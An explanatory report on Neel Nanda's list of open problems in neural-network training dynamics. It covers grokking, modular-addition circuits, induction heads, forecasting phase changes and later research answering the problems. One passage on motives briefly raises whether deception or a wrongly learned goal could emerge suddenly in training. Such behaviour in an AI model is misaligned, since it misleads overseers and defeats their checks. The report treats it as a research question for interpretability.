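# Neel Nanda's open problems in training dynamics: grokking, phase changes and circuit formation

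## The post, the two studies behind it and the difficulty ratings

"Analysing Training Dynamics" is a blog post that lists 37 research problems about what happens inside neural networks while they train. Neel Nanda, a mechanistic interpretability researcher, published it on the forum LessWrong on 4 January 2023. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithms that a trained neural network's weights carry out, and Nanda wrote the post for newcomers to the field who wanted a first project. It is the sixth post in his sequence *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, after an introduction and posts on toy language models, real language models, algorithmic tasks and superposition (the packing of more features into a network than it has dimensions). Its problem numbers begin with 5 because the introduction contains no problems.

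### Training, checkpoints and circuits

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on its weights, sometimes billions of adjustable numbers. Training usually starts from random weights. The network makes predictions on some examples, a formula turns its errors into a single number, the loss, and an optimisation procedure nudges every weight to lower the loss. After thousands of steps the network performs its task well, though nobody has written down how it does so. Researchers also compute the loss on examples kept out of training, which is called the test loss. If the test loss is high while the training loss is low, the network has memorised its training examples without learning the rule behind them.

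A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved at one moment of training. With a few hundred of them, a researcher can later examine the network at any stage.

Most of the problems concern transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and usually a block of neurons (an MLP), which processes each position separately. A circuit is a set of these parts that together perform one identifiable task. To test whether a supposed circuit performs its task, researchers ablate it, which means they delete its contribution and see what the network can no longer do.

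### Grokking in modular addition

Nanda motivates the problems with two studies he had worked on. One is about grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and generalises to unseen data only much later, often abruptly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add two numbers modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it climbed to nearly 100%.

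The network had learned to add using trigonometry. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the frequency k is a whole number, and represents that position by a sine and a cosine. The attention heads and neurons then combine the positions of a and b through the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and its counterpart for the sine, which amounts to rotating by wa and then by wb. A sum that passes 113 comes round the circle again, so taking the remainder needs no extra step. The network scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

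One frequency would not be enough in practice. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by eight scores 0.998 against 1 for the right one, because 14 × 8 = 112, just short of the 113 that makes a full turn. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added their scores, so the waves reinforce each other at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. The evidence for this account is strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Deleting any one of the five made the network clearly worse, and deleting everything except the five cut its loss by 70%.

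Knowing the algorithm let them define two progress measures, which change steadily during training and show a capability forming before the usual scores do. For *restricted loss*, they remove everything except the key frequencies from a checkpoint's outputs and compute the loss. It is low only if the trigonometric algorithm already works. For *excluded loss*, they remove only the key frequencies and compute the loss on the training pairs. A low value means that the network is relying on memorization.

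Plotted over training, these measures divide it into three phases:

- **Memorisation**, up to about epoch 1,400. Training loss and excluded loss fall together, and restricted loss stays high.
- **Circuit formation**, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400. The ordinary curves are flat, low for training and high for test. Meanwhile excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, as the network shifts from memory to the algorithm.
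- **Cleanup**, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000. Test loss suddenly drops.

The jump therefore comes after the circuit has formed. Until the cleanup, leftover memorisation adds enough noise to spoil the answers on unseen pairs. Weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training, removes the memorisation because the trigonometric circuit can solve the task with smaller weights. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks did not grok, and with enough training data, test performance no longer lagged behind training performance.

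Both progress measures require the five key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read off the finished network, so the smooth curves can be computed only after training. They concede that they have no way to predict when the jump will come, and finding one is Problem 5.4. The measures also fit only this task, and finding them took a great deal of manual work. In a later review of his first write-up of the research, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda said he was proud of it but thought that people often overrate it.

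### Induction heads

The other study, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), followed one kind of attention head through the training of 34 transformer language models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "sat" records that "cat" came just before. At the second "cat", the induction head uses that record to attend to "sat" and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. The same rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so it doesn't rely on memorised phrases. It requires two heads in different layers, so an ordinary one-layer model cannot do it.

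Olsson and colleagues found that these heads appear suddenly. In models with more than one layer, they formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, which for the large models is 1 or 2% of the way through. In the same window, the models became much better at in-context learning, meaning the use of earlier text to predict later text. The researchers measured this by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. The difference was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss here) before the window and about 0.4 after it, and it stayed at that level for the rest of training in both small and large models. The change was big enough to leave a visible bump in the overall loss curve, where the loss briefly fell faster. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

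Models' predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* changed over the window as one would expect from an induction head. They became far better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", since the name had already occurred several times, and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had always preceded "Dursley" earlier in the passage.

Induction heads and in-context learning could still appear together because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues intervened. They altered the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key, the label by which heads find a position, with the key of the token before it. This does the earlier head's job, so a single layer is enough for induction. With this change, one-layer models acquired the in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and two-layer models acquired it sooner. As a more direct test, the researchers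 also deleted heads from trained models. In small models made only of attention layers, deleting the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. But as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, such a deletion only shows that the model needs the head at that checkpoint. Connecting the head to how the ability arose requires an experiment on how the head forms, such as altering the keys.

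The case is weaker for large models. The same sudden change appeared in every model up to the largest, which had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters (weights). Some heads in that model met the definition of an induction head while also doing something more abstract, such as matching words between English, French and German. But Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for each large model and no full set of deletions, and they describe this evidence as correlational. The large-model data also don't rule out their rival explanation, that the window may be when a model first learns to chain heads across layers, and that induction heads are only one of several results.

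### Why Nanda wanted the problems solved

Nanda was most curious about phase changes, which are sudden improvements in one capability over a short stretch of training. He predicted that most circuits form in phase changes, while the total loss stays smooth because each circuit affects it only slightly. Induction heads would then be unusual only in being important enough to show up in the loss curve. If the prediction is right, a capability could arrive abruptly with almost no visible change in the loss, the number that developers watch most closely. Problem 5.31, the most ambitious on the list, is to find evidence for or against a version of this idea.

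Nanda's own grokking result fits the prediction only loosely, because the circuit took about 8,000 epochs to form, while the test score changed suddenly. The post warns that changes look sharper in accuracy than in loss, and sharper on a logarithmic time axis than on a linear one. He advised plotting both accuracy and loss on both kinds of axis, and was less impressed by a phase change that shows up only in accuracy.

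The longer-term motives concern safety. Good progress measures might let researchers track an emerging capability, or even predict it. Nanda also wanted to know whether deception or a wrongly learned goal would develop suddenly or gradually, if at all, and whether researchers could steer training away from such outcomes, for example by adding an interpretability measure to the loss. Another motive was the health of the field. If mechanistic interpretability can fully reverse-engineer networks, as its researchers claim, it should be able to clear up some of the standing mysteries of deep learning, and trying to do so would test that claim.

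Nanda also gave reasons against studying training dynamics. His priority was to understand particular frontier systems, and he doubted that this required knowing how they trained, though it might if finished models turn out to be full of "vestigial organs" left over from early training. He also worried that superficial insights would help people build better models faster without making those models any easier to understand. A month later, in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), he said the core of the field was understanding the finished network. He recalled that most of his effort in the grokking work had gone into the finished network, and that the account of its training "just fell out" of that. In the post, he likewise advised newcomers to understand the final model first.

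Much of the work can be done without training new models. Nanda pointed readers to his own toy language models, which have around 200 checkpoints each, and to the Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, which have 143 each. He also pointed them to ten GPT-2 models from Stanford's CRFM (five small and five medium), each with a different random seed and 600 checkpoints.

### Ratings, groups and numbering

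Nanda gave every problem in the sequence a difficulty rating, though he called the ratings rough, subjective guesses. An A problem suits a beginner and should take a few days to two weeks, after some preparation. B problems are also approachable for beginners but need several weeks or more. C problems are harder or vaguer, and about the size of a two-to-three-month internship project. D problems are ambitious ideas that Nanda had only sketched, so whoever takes one on must first work out what the project is. Some problems have a range, such as B-C, because they have easy and hard versions. Nanda also starred the problems he found exciting, but more than half of this list has a star, so the star does not narrow the choice much.

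Two public lists collect the sequence's problems. Jay Bailey made a spreadsheet so that readers could sort the problems by difficulty, find collaborators and avoid duplicating work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a tracker on the document platform Coda, serves the same purpose. It has 38 rows for this post, each with a single difficulty letter, of which 6 are A, 23 B, 8 C and 1 D. The problems fall into five groups.

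| Group | Numbers in the post | Numbers in the tracker | Ratings in the tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding grokking | 5.1–5.8 | 5.1–5.8 | 5 B, 3 C |
| Lottery tickets | 5.9–5.14 | 5.9–5.14 | 5 B, 1 C |
| Fine-tuning | 5.15–5.20 | 5.15–5.21 | 1 A, 4 B, 2 C |
| Language models | 5.21–5.31 | 5.22–5.32 | 2 A, 6 B, 2 C, 1 D |
| Path dependence | 5.32–5.37 | 5.33–5.38 | 3 A, 3 B |

"Lottery tickets" refers to the idea that some parts of a network become important because their random starting values happened to be good. Fine-tuning is training a finished model further on new data. Path dependence is the extent to which similar training runs end in different solutions because of chance differences such as the random seed. The tracker's separate page for this category, *Analysing Training Dynamics*, splits the language-model group in two and puts most of the searches for phase changes under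 their own heading.

The post and the tracker number the problems differently because Nanda left one fine-tuning item in the post without a number. It comes after 5.17 and suggests copying internal activity between the original and the fine-tuned model to see which parts have changed. This item is 5.18 in the tracker, so the post's 5.18 is the tracker's 5.19, and so on. This report uses the post's numbers from here on. The difficulty ratings also differ in places. The last problem is to find a task whose circuits are understood and on which Git Re-Basin, a technique for blending the weights of two separately trained networks, works. Nanda rated it C-D, but the tracker lists it as A, the beginner rating, which looks like a mistake.

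### What became of the list

On 19 July 2024 Nanda added a note to the sequence's introduction saying that the sequence was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a source of problems worth working on. As an example of what it lacked, he gave sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a network's internal activity into many separate, more readable features.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a broad review with the same title as the Coda tracker, added to the existing sources of open problems. Nanda was one of about two dozen researchers who wrote it, from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere. His own interests had also moved on. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described himself as a convert to probes, simple classifiers that detect a property from a network's internal activity. He also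 said he wanted interpretability to do "model biology", which means examining models that behave worryingly and establishing whether there is cause for concern. In December 2025 he published a statement of his outlook, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

The Coda tracker is little help in finding out which problems people later solved. In all 38 rows for training dynamics, the columns for existing work and work in progress are empty. This is weak evidence of neglect, since entries appear only when somebody submits them, few of the dated entries are later than 2023, and finished work is rare in the neighbouring categories too. Researchers can also answer a question without seeing the list, and Nanda suspected that some of the problems had been solved before he posted them. Readers therefore have to match later work to the problems by content, whether or not it cites them.

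## The grokking problems: digit addition, chosen frequencies and predicting the jump

The first six problems concern small networks that learn arithmetic. Later work has answered one of them and parts of the other five.

| Problem | Question | Rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | Why does five-digit addition have a separate phase change for each digit? | B | Answered |
| 5.2 | Why do those phase changes come in the order they do? | C | Partly answered |
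| 5.3 | Why do the first two principal components show the phases of training so clearly? | B | Partly answered |
| 5.4 | Can we predict when grokking will happen? | C | Partly answered |
| 5.5 | Why does the network choose particular frequencies, and why does it sometimes switch? | C | Partly answered |
| 5.6 | Does adding a progress measure to the loss speed up or stop grokking? | B-C | Partly answered |

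The ratings for 5.1, 5.2 and 5.5 come from the Coda tracker, the others from the post.

### Adding five-digit numbers

Besides studying modular addition, Nanda trained a one-layer transformer to add ordinary five-digit numbers. The answer has six digits, counting a leading 0 or 1, and the loss on each digit dropped suddenly at a different time. With 15-digit numbers, there were 16 drops.

Quirke (2023), in *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition*, proposed an explanation without running any experiments. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, then trained a network and tested a version of it. They split addition into five small tasks:

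- *Base add* adds the two digits in a column and ignores carries, so 7 + 9 gives 6.
- *Make carry* checks whether the two digits reach 10.
- *Make sum 9* checks whether they add up to exactly 9.
- *Use carry* adds 1 if the column to the right made a carry.
- *Use sum 9* passes a carry on through a column that adds up to 9.

The network should tend to learn the tasks that matter most often first. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to 10 or more and another 10 add up to exactly 9. In a middle column, base add alone is therefore right about half the time. Adding use carry fixes roughly another 45% of cases, and adding use sum 9 fixes the last 5%. The use carry task also doesn't help until base add works. So the network should learn base add first, then use carry, then use sum 9.

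The network mostly behaved this way. In the tens, hundreds and thousands columns, the loss fell faster on questions that need only base add than on questions with a carry. The units digit, which never receives a carry, quickly reached the lowest loss. Quirke and Barez also located some of the tasks inside the network. Deleting one of its three attention heads raised the loss on base-add questions from 0.05 to 3.7, while deleting either of the other two raised it to 0.08 at most. These results are a good answer to 5.1. The network works out each digit almost independently, from that column and its nearest neighbours, so it can improve at one digit while the rest stay the same.

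The same design explains the network's main error, as in 445 + 555 = 1000. To write a middle digit, the network combines base add for that column, make carry and make sum 9 for the next column to the right, and make carry for the column after that. This is enough for 45 + 55, where the hundreds column is empty, the tens add to 9 and the units make a carry, so the network correctly writes 1 in the hundreds.

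In 445 + 555, the hundreds digits add up to 9, so the thousands digit is 1 only if the tens column carries. The tens digits also add up to 9, so they carry only if the units do. The units do carry, but they are one column further than the network checks, so this method gives 0 for the thousands digit instead of 1. A person avoids the problem by working from right to left, but the network writes the leftmost digit first, so it would have to work out every carry before writing anything.

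A second layer makes this possible. In *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025) report accuracy of about 99% for the one-layer network and more than 99.999% for a two-layer network. They had also added extra examples of rare carries to the training data, so the second layer was not the only change. The two-layer network first sorts the columns into those that certainly carry, those that certainly don't, and those that add up to 9 and might carry. It then resolves the uncertain columns from right to left before writing the first digit. All fifteen two-layer addition networks they trained next, for numbers of 5 to 15 digits, used this algorithm. The public *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* credits Quirke's work on addition, but under two problems from other posts in the sequence (2.37 and 3.8).

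The order of the phase changes (5.2) is less settled. Nanda asked about the order in which the network learns the digits, but the five tasks predict the order in which it masters different kinds of question. According to the write-up that Quirke quotes, the digit order was "not stable between runs", though tokens 0 and 1 tended to come first. Quirke took token 0 to be the units digit, which would make sense because the easiest digit would be learned early. But the network writes from left to right, so token 0 may well be the leading digit.

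Quirke and Barez have results that fit this second reading. The highest of the five columns had a lower loss than the middle columns from the start of training, as it did with different seeds and in 10- and 15-digit addition. They noticed that the network uses all its heads on this column at the equals sign, though its usual method doesn't require all of them. They assumed the extra computation helps but had not worked out how.

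### Why a network picks certain frequencies

A network can use any of 56 different frequencies to add modulo 113, and Nanda's relied on five. Problem 5.5 is to explain why the network learned those five, and why the frequencies it uses sometimes change during training.

The most detailed answer comes from a simpler network, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained to add modulo 23 in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. It has 512 neurons and no attention heads, and there are only 11 possible frequencies. Each neuron's random initial weights contain a little of all 11, but by the end of training each neuron has just one. Its input weight for the number j is then α cos(ωj + φ), and its output weight for the answer j is β cos(ωj + ψ). Here ω = 2πk/23 for frequency k, α and β set the size of the waves, and the phases φ and ψ shift them sideways.

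Given the numbers x and y, the neuron receives α cos(ωx + φ) + α cos(ωy + φ), which equals 2α cos(ω(x − y)/2) cos(ω(x + y)/2 + φ). If the neuron squares this input, the result contains the term cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ). The output wave lines up with this term and favours the answer x + y only if ψ = 2φ. He and colleagues therefore define the misalignment as D = 2φ − ψ, measured around the circle. Their network used ReLU neurons, which set negative inputs to zero, but its accuracy stayed perfect when they replaced ReLU with squaring after training.

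Early in training, when the weights are small, the sizes of each frequency in a squaring neuron grow at these rates, with p = 23:

- dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D
- dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D

Meanwhile D drifts towards zero. A frequency that starts large and well aligned grows quickly, and its growth speeds up as it gets larger. The frequencies inside a neuron don't interfere with one another at this stage. He and colleagues prove that if they all start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment dominates with high probability. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism, after the idea behind Problems 5.9–5.14. In a separate run with held-out pairs, weight decay then removed the other frequencies from each neuron, and the test loss fell sharply during this process.

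This explains the choice of frequency within a neuron, but Nanda asked about the whole network. Different neurons settle on different frequencies, and together the 512 neurons kept all 11. Keeping them all also works best in this design. With 128 neurons, He and colleagues measured a loss of about 0.03 using four frequencies and less than 10⁻¹⁴ using the full set. By that standard, a transformer that keeps five of 56 frequencies seems to keep too few. A likely reason for the difference is that all the transformer's neurons read the numbers through one shared set of weights, so training can drop a frequency for all of them at once. In the simpler network, each neuron has its own weights for every number.

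575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* matches Nanda's case more closely. It documents a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, with 400 checkpoints. The finished network used frequencies 21, 26, 34 and 44. Frequency 34 formed a clean circle by epoch 4,100, and the other three did so between epochs 8,400 and 10,300, around the time test accuracy jumped. Two other frequencies were temporary. Frequency 25 accounted for 7% of the variation in the number representations at epoch 12,000 before training removed it, and frequency 6 reached 2.8% and then fell to 0.1%. This may be the switching that Nanda noticed, but 575-lab doesn't explain it.

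An earlier run with the same seed, settings and training pairs learned the same four frequencies but also kept frequency 6. 575-lab attributes this to tiny rounding differences in the graphics processor, which grew over 40,000 steps. Two runs would be very unlikely to share four frequencies out of 56 by chance, so the starting weights or the training pairs must determine most of the outcome, as He and colleagues' account would suggest. But frequency 6 was evidently close enough to the borderline for rounding errors to determine whether the model kept it, and no theory based on the starting weights alone could predict that.

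### Principal components of a training run

Principal component analysis finds the few directions in which a large set of measurements varies most. Nanda applied it to the checkpoints of a grokking run, using either the network's outputs on every question or all its weights. The phases of training are easy to see on a plot of the first two components. Nanda guessed that one component very roughly contrasts the memorising circuit with the generalising one. He had some success in predicting grokking from the components, but he had calculated them from all the checkpoints, including those after the jump.

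In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) removed this flaw by recalculating the first component at each step from the weights up to that point. In earlier work on modular arithmetic, Xu had found that a single component captured 68–83% of the movement of the weights, far more than in a random walk with steps of the same length. The new study added two tasks. In SCAN, the network turns commands such as "jump twice" into a series of actions, and in Dyck it counts the open brackets at each point in a sequence.

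The first component's share of the movement fell before grokking in modular arithmetic and Dyck but only after it in SCAN, so it cannot reliably predict grokking across tasks. Xu studied the geometry of training rather than its circuits, so this result does not settle Nanda's guess about what the components mean.

### Forecasting the jump

Nanda wanted a way to predict grokking "that doesn't use any future information". Xu's main proposal is the *commutator defect*, which measures how much the order of two training steps matters. From the current weights, Xu takes a small step on one batch of examples, A, and then a step on another, B, and calls the resulting weights θ_AB. Going back and taking the steps in the opposite order gives θ_BA. The defect is

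‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖)

where the double bars mean length, and ηg_A and ηg_B are the steps that each batch would cause from the starting point. If the slope of the loss is the same everywhere nearby, the order makes no difference and the defect is zero. A large defect means that the loss surface is strongly curved. Xu measures it five times at regular intervals and takes the median. The warning comes when this median first exceeds both 20 and ten times its level at the start of training.

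In Dyck, the warning came before grokking in all 15 runs that grokked. For SCAN, Xu reports 11 out of 11, but this leaves out a twelfth run that grokked with no detectable warning. The fairer figure is 11 out of 12, which is still impressive. The warning meets Nanda's condition because it depends only on measurements already taken. Xu had also fixed the two cut-offs in the earlier work on modular arithmetic, so SCAN and Dyck were new tests of them. False alarms are harder to judge because only two of the 29 runs in the main experiments failed to grok.

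Predicting *when* the jump will come is harder. At slow learning rates, the warning came only 3–10% of the way into the wait for grokking, so a network's developers would know that a jump was coming but not whether it would be soon. Xu fit a formula for the lead time in SCAN, 0.149 × T^1.18, where T is the step at which the network groks. The fit is close (R² = 0.990), but it comes from runs that had already grokked. It also can't hold for long runs. For any T above about 39,000 steps, the formula puts the warning before the start of training, and Xu's slowest SCAN run took about 115,000 steps.

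Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, tried to predict when a network will generalise. They measured how widely the activity in the last layer before the output spreads over different directions. Their measure, normalised spectral entropy, is −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log d, where pₖ is the share of the variation along the k-th of d directions. It equals 1 when the variation is spread evenly and 0 when it all lies along one direction. In each of ten runs on modular arithmetic, the entropy fell below 0.609 before the network generalised, by an average of 1,020 steps.

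A second formula estimates the remaining time from how far the entropy is still above 0.609. Its average error was 4.1%, but R² was only 0.543, so the formula accounts for little more than half of the variation in the remaining time. The 95% interval extends 6,000 steps either way, and the average lead time was 12,370 steps, so a typical forecast would be that the network will grok some 6,000 to 18,000 steps from now.

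Each entropy reading uses only information available at that point in training, but Truong and colleagues found the threshold by looking at runs that had grokked. The threshold also differs between tasks, and was 0.655 for combining permutations of five objects. Someone who has already seen a task grok could use its threshold to forecast another run, but they would not know which threshold to use on a new task, where a forecast would be most useful. A fall in entropy also doesn't guarantee grokking, because the entropy collapsed in simpler networks without attention that never grokked.

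### Putting a progress measure into the loss

Problem 5.6 is about Nanda's own measures, restricted and excluded loss. To train on either, a researcher would have to choose the key frequencies in advance. This would give the network part of the solution, so it would not be very surprising if it grokked sooner. Nanda's version of restricted loss also includes the test pairs, which a fair experiment would have to leave out. A more interesting test would use a measure that favours generalising solutions without specifying one.

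DeMoss and colleagues (2024) came close to this. According to Truong and colleagues, the DeMoss team induced grokking by adding a penalty based on the spectral entropy of the weights, which pushes the network towards simpler, more compressible weights. The forecast uses a different entropy, which describes the network's activity, but the result still shows that adding a general measure of simplicity to the loss can induce grokking.

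Other experiments changed the training process without adding anything to the loss. Lee and colleagues (2024) sped up grokking with Grokfast, which amplifies the slowly changing part of the gradient. Xu perturbed the weights to increase the commutator defect, and grokking happened roughly 32% sooner in SCAN and 50% sooner in Dyck. The same kind of perturbation had no effect in modular arithmetic, and a stronger one made SCAN training unstable. Blocking movement away from the main path of the weights delayed or prevented grokking in all three tasks.

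Truong and colleagues tested their entropy measure by mixing the network's internal representations during training to stop the entropy from collapsing. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.044). When they also kept the overall size of the weights on its usual course, the delay grew to about 8,300 steps and the evidence was much stronger. So there are several ways to speed up or delay grokking, which was half of Nanda's question. None of these experiments trained on restricted or excluded loss.

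### Whether grokking is worth studying

Nearly all of this evidence comes from conditions designed to produce grokking. Xu used strong weight decay because grokking would have taken too long without it, and gave the Dyck network only 50 training sequences. Nanda's network no longer generalised late once it had enough data. An explanation of grokking could therefore be correct and still have little to do with how large models learn. Truong and colleagues do cite a 2025 report of similar behaviour in the training of large language models, occurring at different times for different parts of the data, but they leave investigating it to future work.

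A more modest defence is that grokking is a good test for research methods. ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* uses modular addition because the change is so obvious that a method which misses it would probably miss subtler ones too. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, since Xu's first component gave early warning in modular arithmetic but came too late in SCAN.

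## Induction heads and phase changes in language models

The last two grokking problems and the lottery-ticket group are about why circuits form suddenly, and most use induction heads as the example. The language-model group is about whether other circuits form suddenly too. Later work has answered five of these 19 problems and parts of another twelve.

| Problem | Question | Rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
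| 5.7–5.8 | Does Adam Jermyn's explanation of phase changes hold in real transformers, and can better toy models refine it? | B | Answered |
| 5.9 | Do induction heads depend on lucky starting weights? | B-C | Partly answered |
| 5.10 | Why do the same heads become induction heads in several of Nanda's toy models? | C | No work found |
| 5.11 | If the final circuit's weights are knocked out at the start, does the network still learn? | B | Partly answered |
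| 5.12–5.13 | Can we predict when two heads will start working together, and which ones? | B | Partly answered |
| 5.14 | Does their cooperation develop suddenly? | B | Answered |
| 5.21 | Does the induction result replicate on public checkpoints? | A-B | Answered |
| 5.22 | Do neurons form suddenly? | B | Partly answered |
| 5.23 | Do the losses on individual tokens reveal more phase changes? | C | Partly answered |
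| 5.24 | How do heads with recognisable attention patterns develop? | A | Answered |
| 5.25–5.27 | Is there a phase change in indirect object identification or its heads? | A (5.25), B | Partly answered |
| 5.28 | Is there one in other simple tasks? | B-C | Partly answered |
| 5.29 | Is there one in "soft" induction heads, such as those that translate? | B | No work found |
| 5.30 | Is there one in benchmark scores? | C | Partly answered |
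| 5.31 | Do many tiny phase changes add up to smooth scaling laws? | D | Partly answered |

The ratings for 5.14 and 5.25 come from the Coda tracker, the others from the post.

### Why several parts produce a jump

Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris proposed an explanation for phase changes in 2022. Some abilities need several parts of a network at once, and improving one part helps very little while the others are still poor. Progress is therefore slow for a long time and then fast, which gives an S-shaped curve.

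The smallest example has two weights, a and b. The network outputs their product, the right answer is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − ab)². Training in very small steps changes the weights at these rates:

- da/dt = b(1 − ab)
- db/dt = a(1 − ab)

How fast each weight grows depends on the size of the other. If both start at 0.01, their product takes 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1 and another 2.2 to reach 0.9. If they start ten times smaller, the product takes 5.8 units to reach 0.1, but going from 0.1 to 0.9 still takes 2.2. If b is already 1, there is no plateau, because a grows at the rate 1 − a, which is fastest at the beginning.

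Jermyn and Shlegeris worked with vectors and matrices, and argued that the plateau gets longer as the number of parts grows. But they found that the plateau vanished when the network had to learn a matrix with no simplifying structure, because some of the network's many learned vectors started out close to something useful. The plateau seemed to return with Adam, a more elaborate training method.

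An induction circuit uses two attention heads. The induction head forms a query from the current token and compares it with keys made from the output of an earlier head, called a previous-token head. Researchers call it composition when one head reads what another has written. Neither head seems to be much use alone, so training puts little pressure on either to form until the other exists.

### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

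*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2024) tested the argument on two-layer transformers with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. Each example showed the network two labelled pictures of handwritten characters, then one of the two characters again, which the network had to label. Labels changed at random between examples, so the network could not memorise them and had to look back at the labelled pictures, as an induction head does. One training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

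At first the network learned only to guess between the two labels it had just seen, which gave 50% accuracy. After a long plateau, accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99%, and the network also succeeded on characters it had never seen. The second-layer heads' attention to the correct label rose at the same time. This attention requires composition, so composition also develops suddenly here (5.14).

To find out why, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they replaced the activity of part of the network with what a perfect version of that part would produce, and let the rest learn. They kept only one second-layer head so they could study a single circuit.

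| What they made perfect | What the loss did |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| The first head's attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole first layer | A drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Finding the right label | Smooth improvement with no plateau |
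| The first layer and copying | Nearly smooth improvement |

The jump therefore seems to come from three parts learning together: the first layer, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label. Matching and copying each improve more or less smoothly once the other parts are in place, as a does when b is already 1. With more possible labels, copying took much longer to learn but matching did not, although researchers had mostly discussed the first layer and matching and assumed that copying was easy. With more characters, matching slowed down instead.

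This strongly supports Jermyn's explanation in a small network. However, clamping the first layer also made the second layer's task easier, because it separated two kinds of information that are normally mixed. Clamping still has an advantage over progress measures, which can show when a part improves without showing whether that part causes the delay. When Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from an ordinary run and made the other parts perfect afterwards, copying also seemed to appear suddenly.

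### What sets the timing

A more exact account comes from Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They simplified a two-layer transformer until they could prove that, starting from zero, its weights can change in only 19 independent ways. In practice, three of the 19 did the work:

- α makes each label attend to the item before it.
- β makes the final item attend to the label that has a matching item attached.
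- γ sends the retrieved label to the output.

Training only these three produced almost the same loss curve as training all 19.

Muşat and colleagues proved that γ emerges first, then β, then α. Untrained attention returns an average of everything in the context, which contains a little of the right answer, so γ can start learning immediately. The untrained first layer also passes on a faint trace of each label's item, which is enough for β to emerge. Once β and γ exist, α grows quickly. The previous-token part is therefore completed last, even though it is in the first layer.

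With N pairs in the context, γ needs time proportional to N, and the whole circuit needs time proportional to N². The proof assumes perfectly distinct inputs and a question that is always about the last pair, so the exact exponent may not hold for ordinary text. But Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that a simple equation using batch size and context size predicts when induction heads form in language models, whatever the size of the model. Formation also depended on how often pairs of neighbouring tokens recur in the training text and how reliably the first token predicts the second.

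Steady input can evidently produce a sudden change, as in the two-weight example. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the examples that most helped induction heads form were spread evenly over training. Useful examples from earlier or later also helped when the researchers moved them into the window of the jump, and the heads kept developing even when the researchers hid 95% of the examples in that window. This is evidence that the jump did not depend on the right examples appearing just then.

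### Lucky starting weights

Nanda asked what would happen if a network began training with a trained previous-token head already in place (5.9). Singh and colleagues tried something close to this with a whole layer. They trained networks from three random seeds, then retrained one of them from its original weights, each time with the trained first layer from one of the three networks frozen in place. The second layer learned much faster with the first layer from its own seed than with either of the others. All three first layers do the same job, but they write their results in different directions, and the starting weights make some directions easier to read. This resembles the lottery ticket hypothesis, although the evidence comes from only three seeds.

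This may also be relevant to problem 5.10. Nanda's toy models with the same number of layers started with the same weights, which could explain why certain heads always became induction heads, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Singh and colleagues also trained the network eight times, each time with a different second-layer head switched on and the other seven off. Every run learned the task, though later than the full network. Seven of these runs therefore learned it without head 3, the most important head in the full network's final circuit (5.11). Nanda suggested trying this on modular addition too, where a network has no spare copies of the circuit in other heads, so the result could be different.

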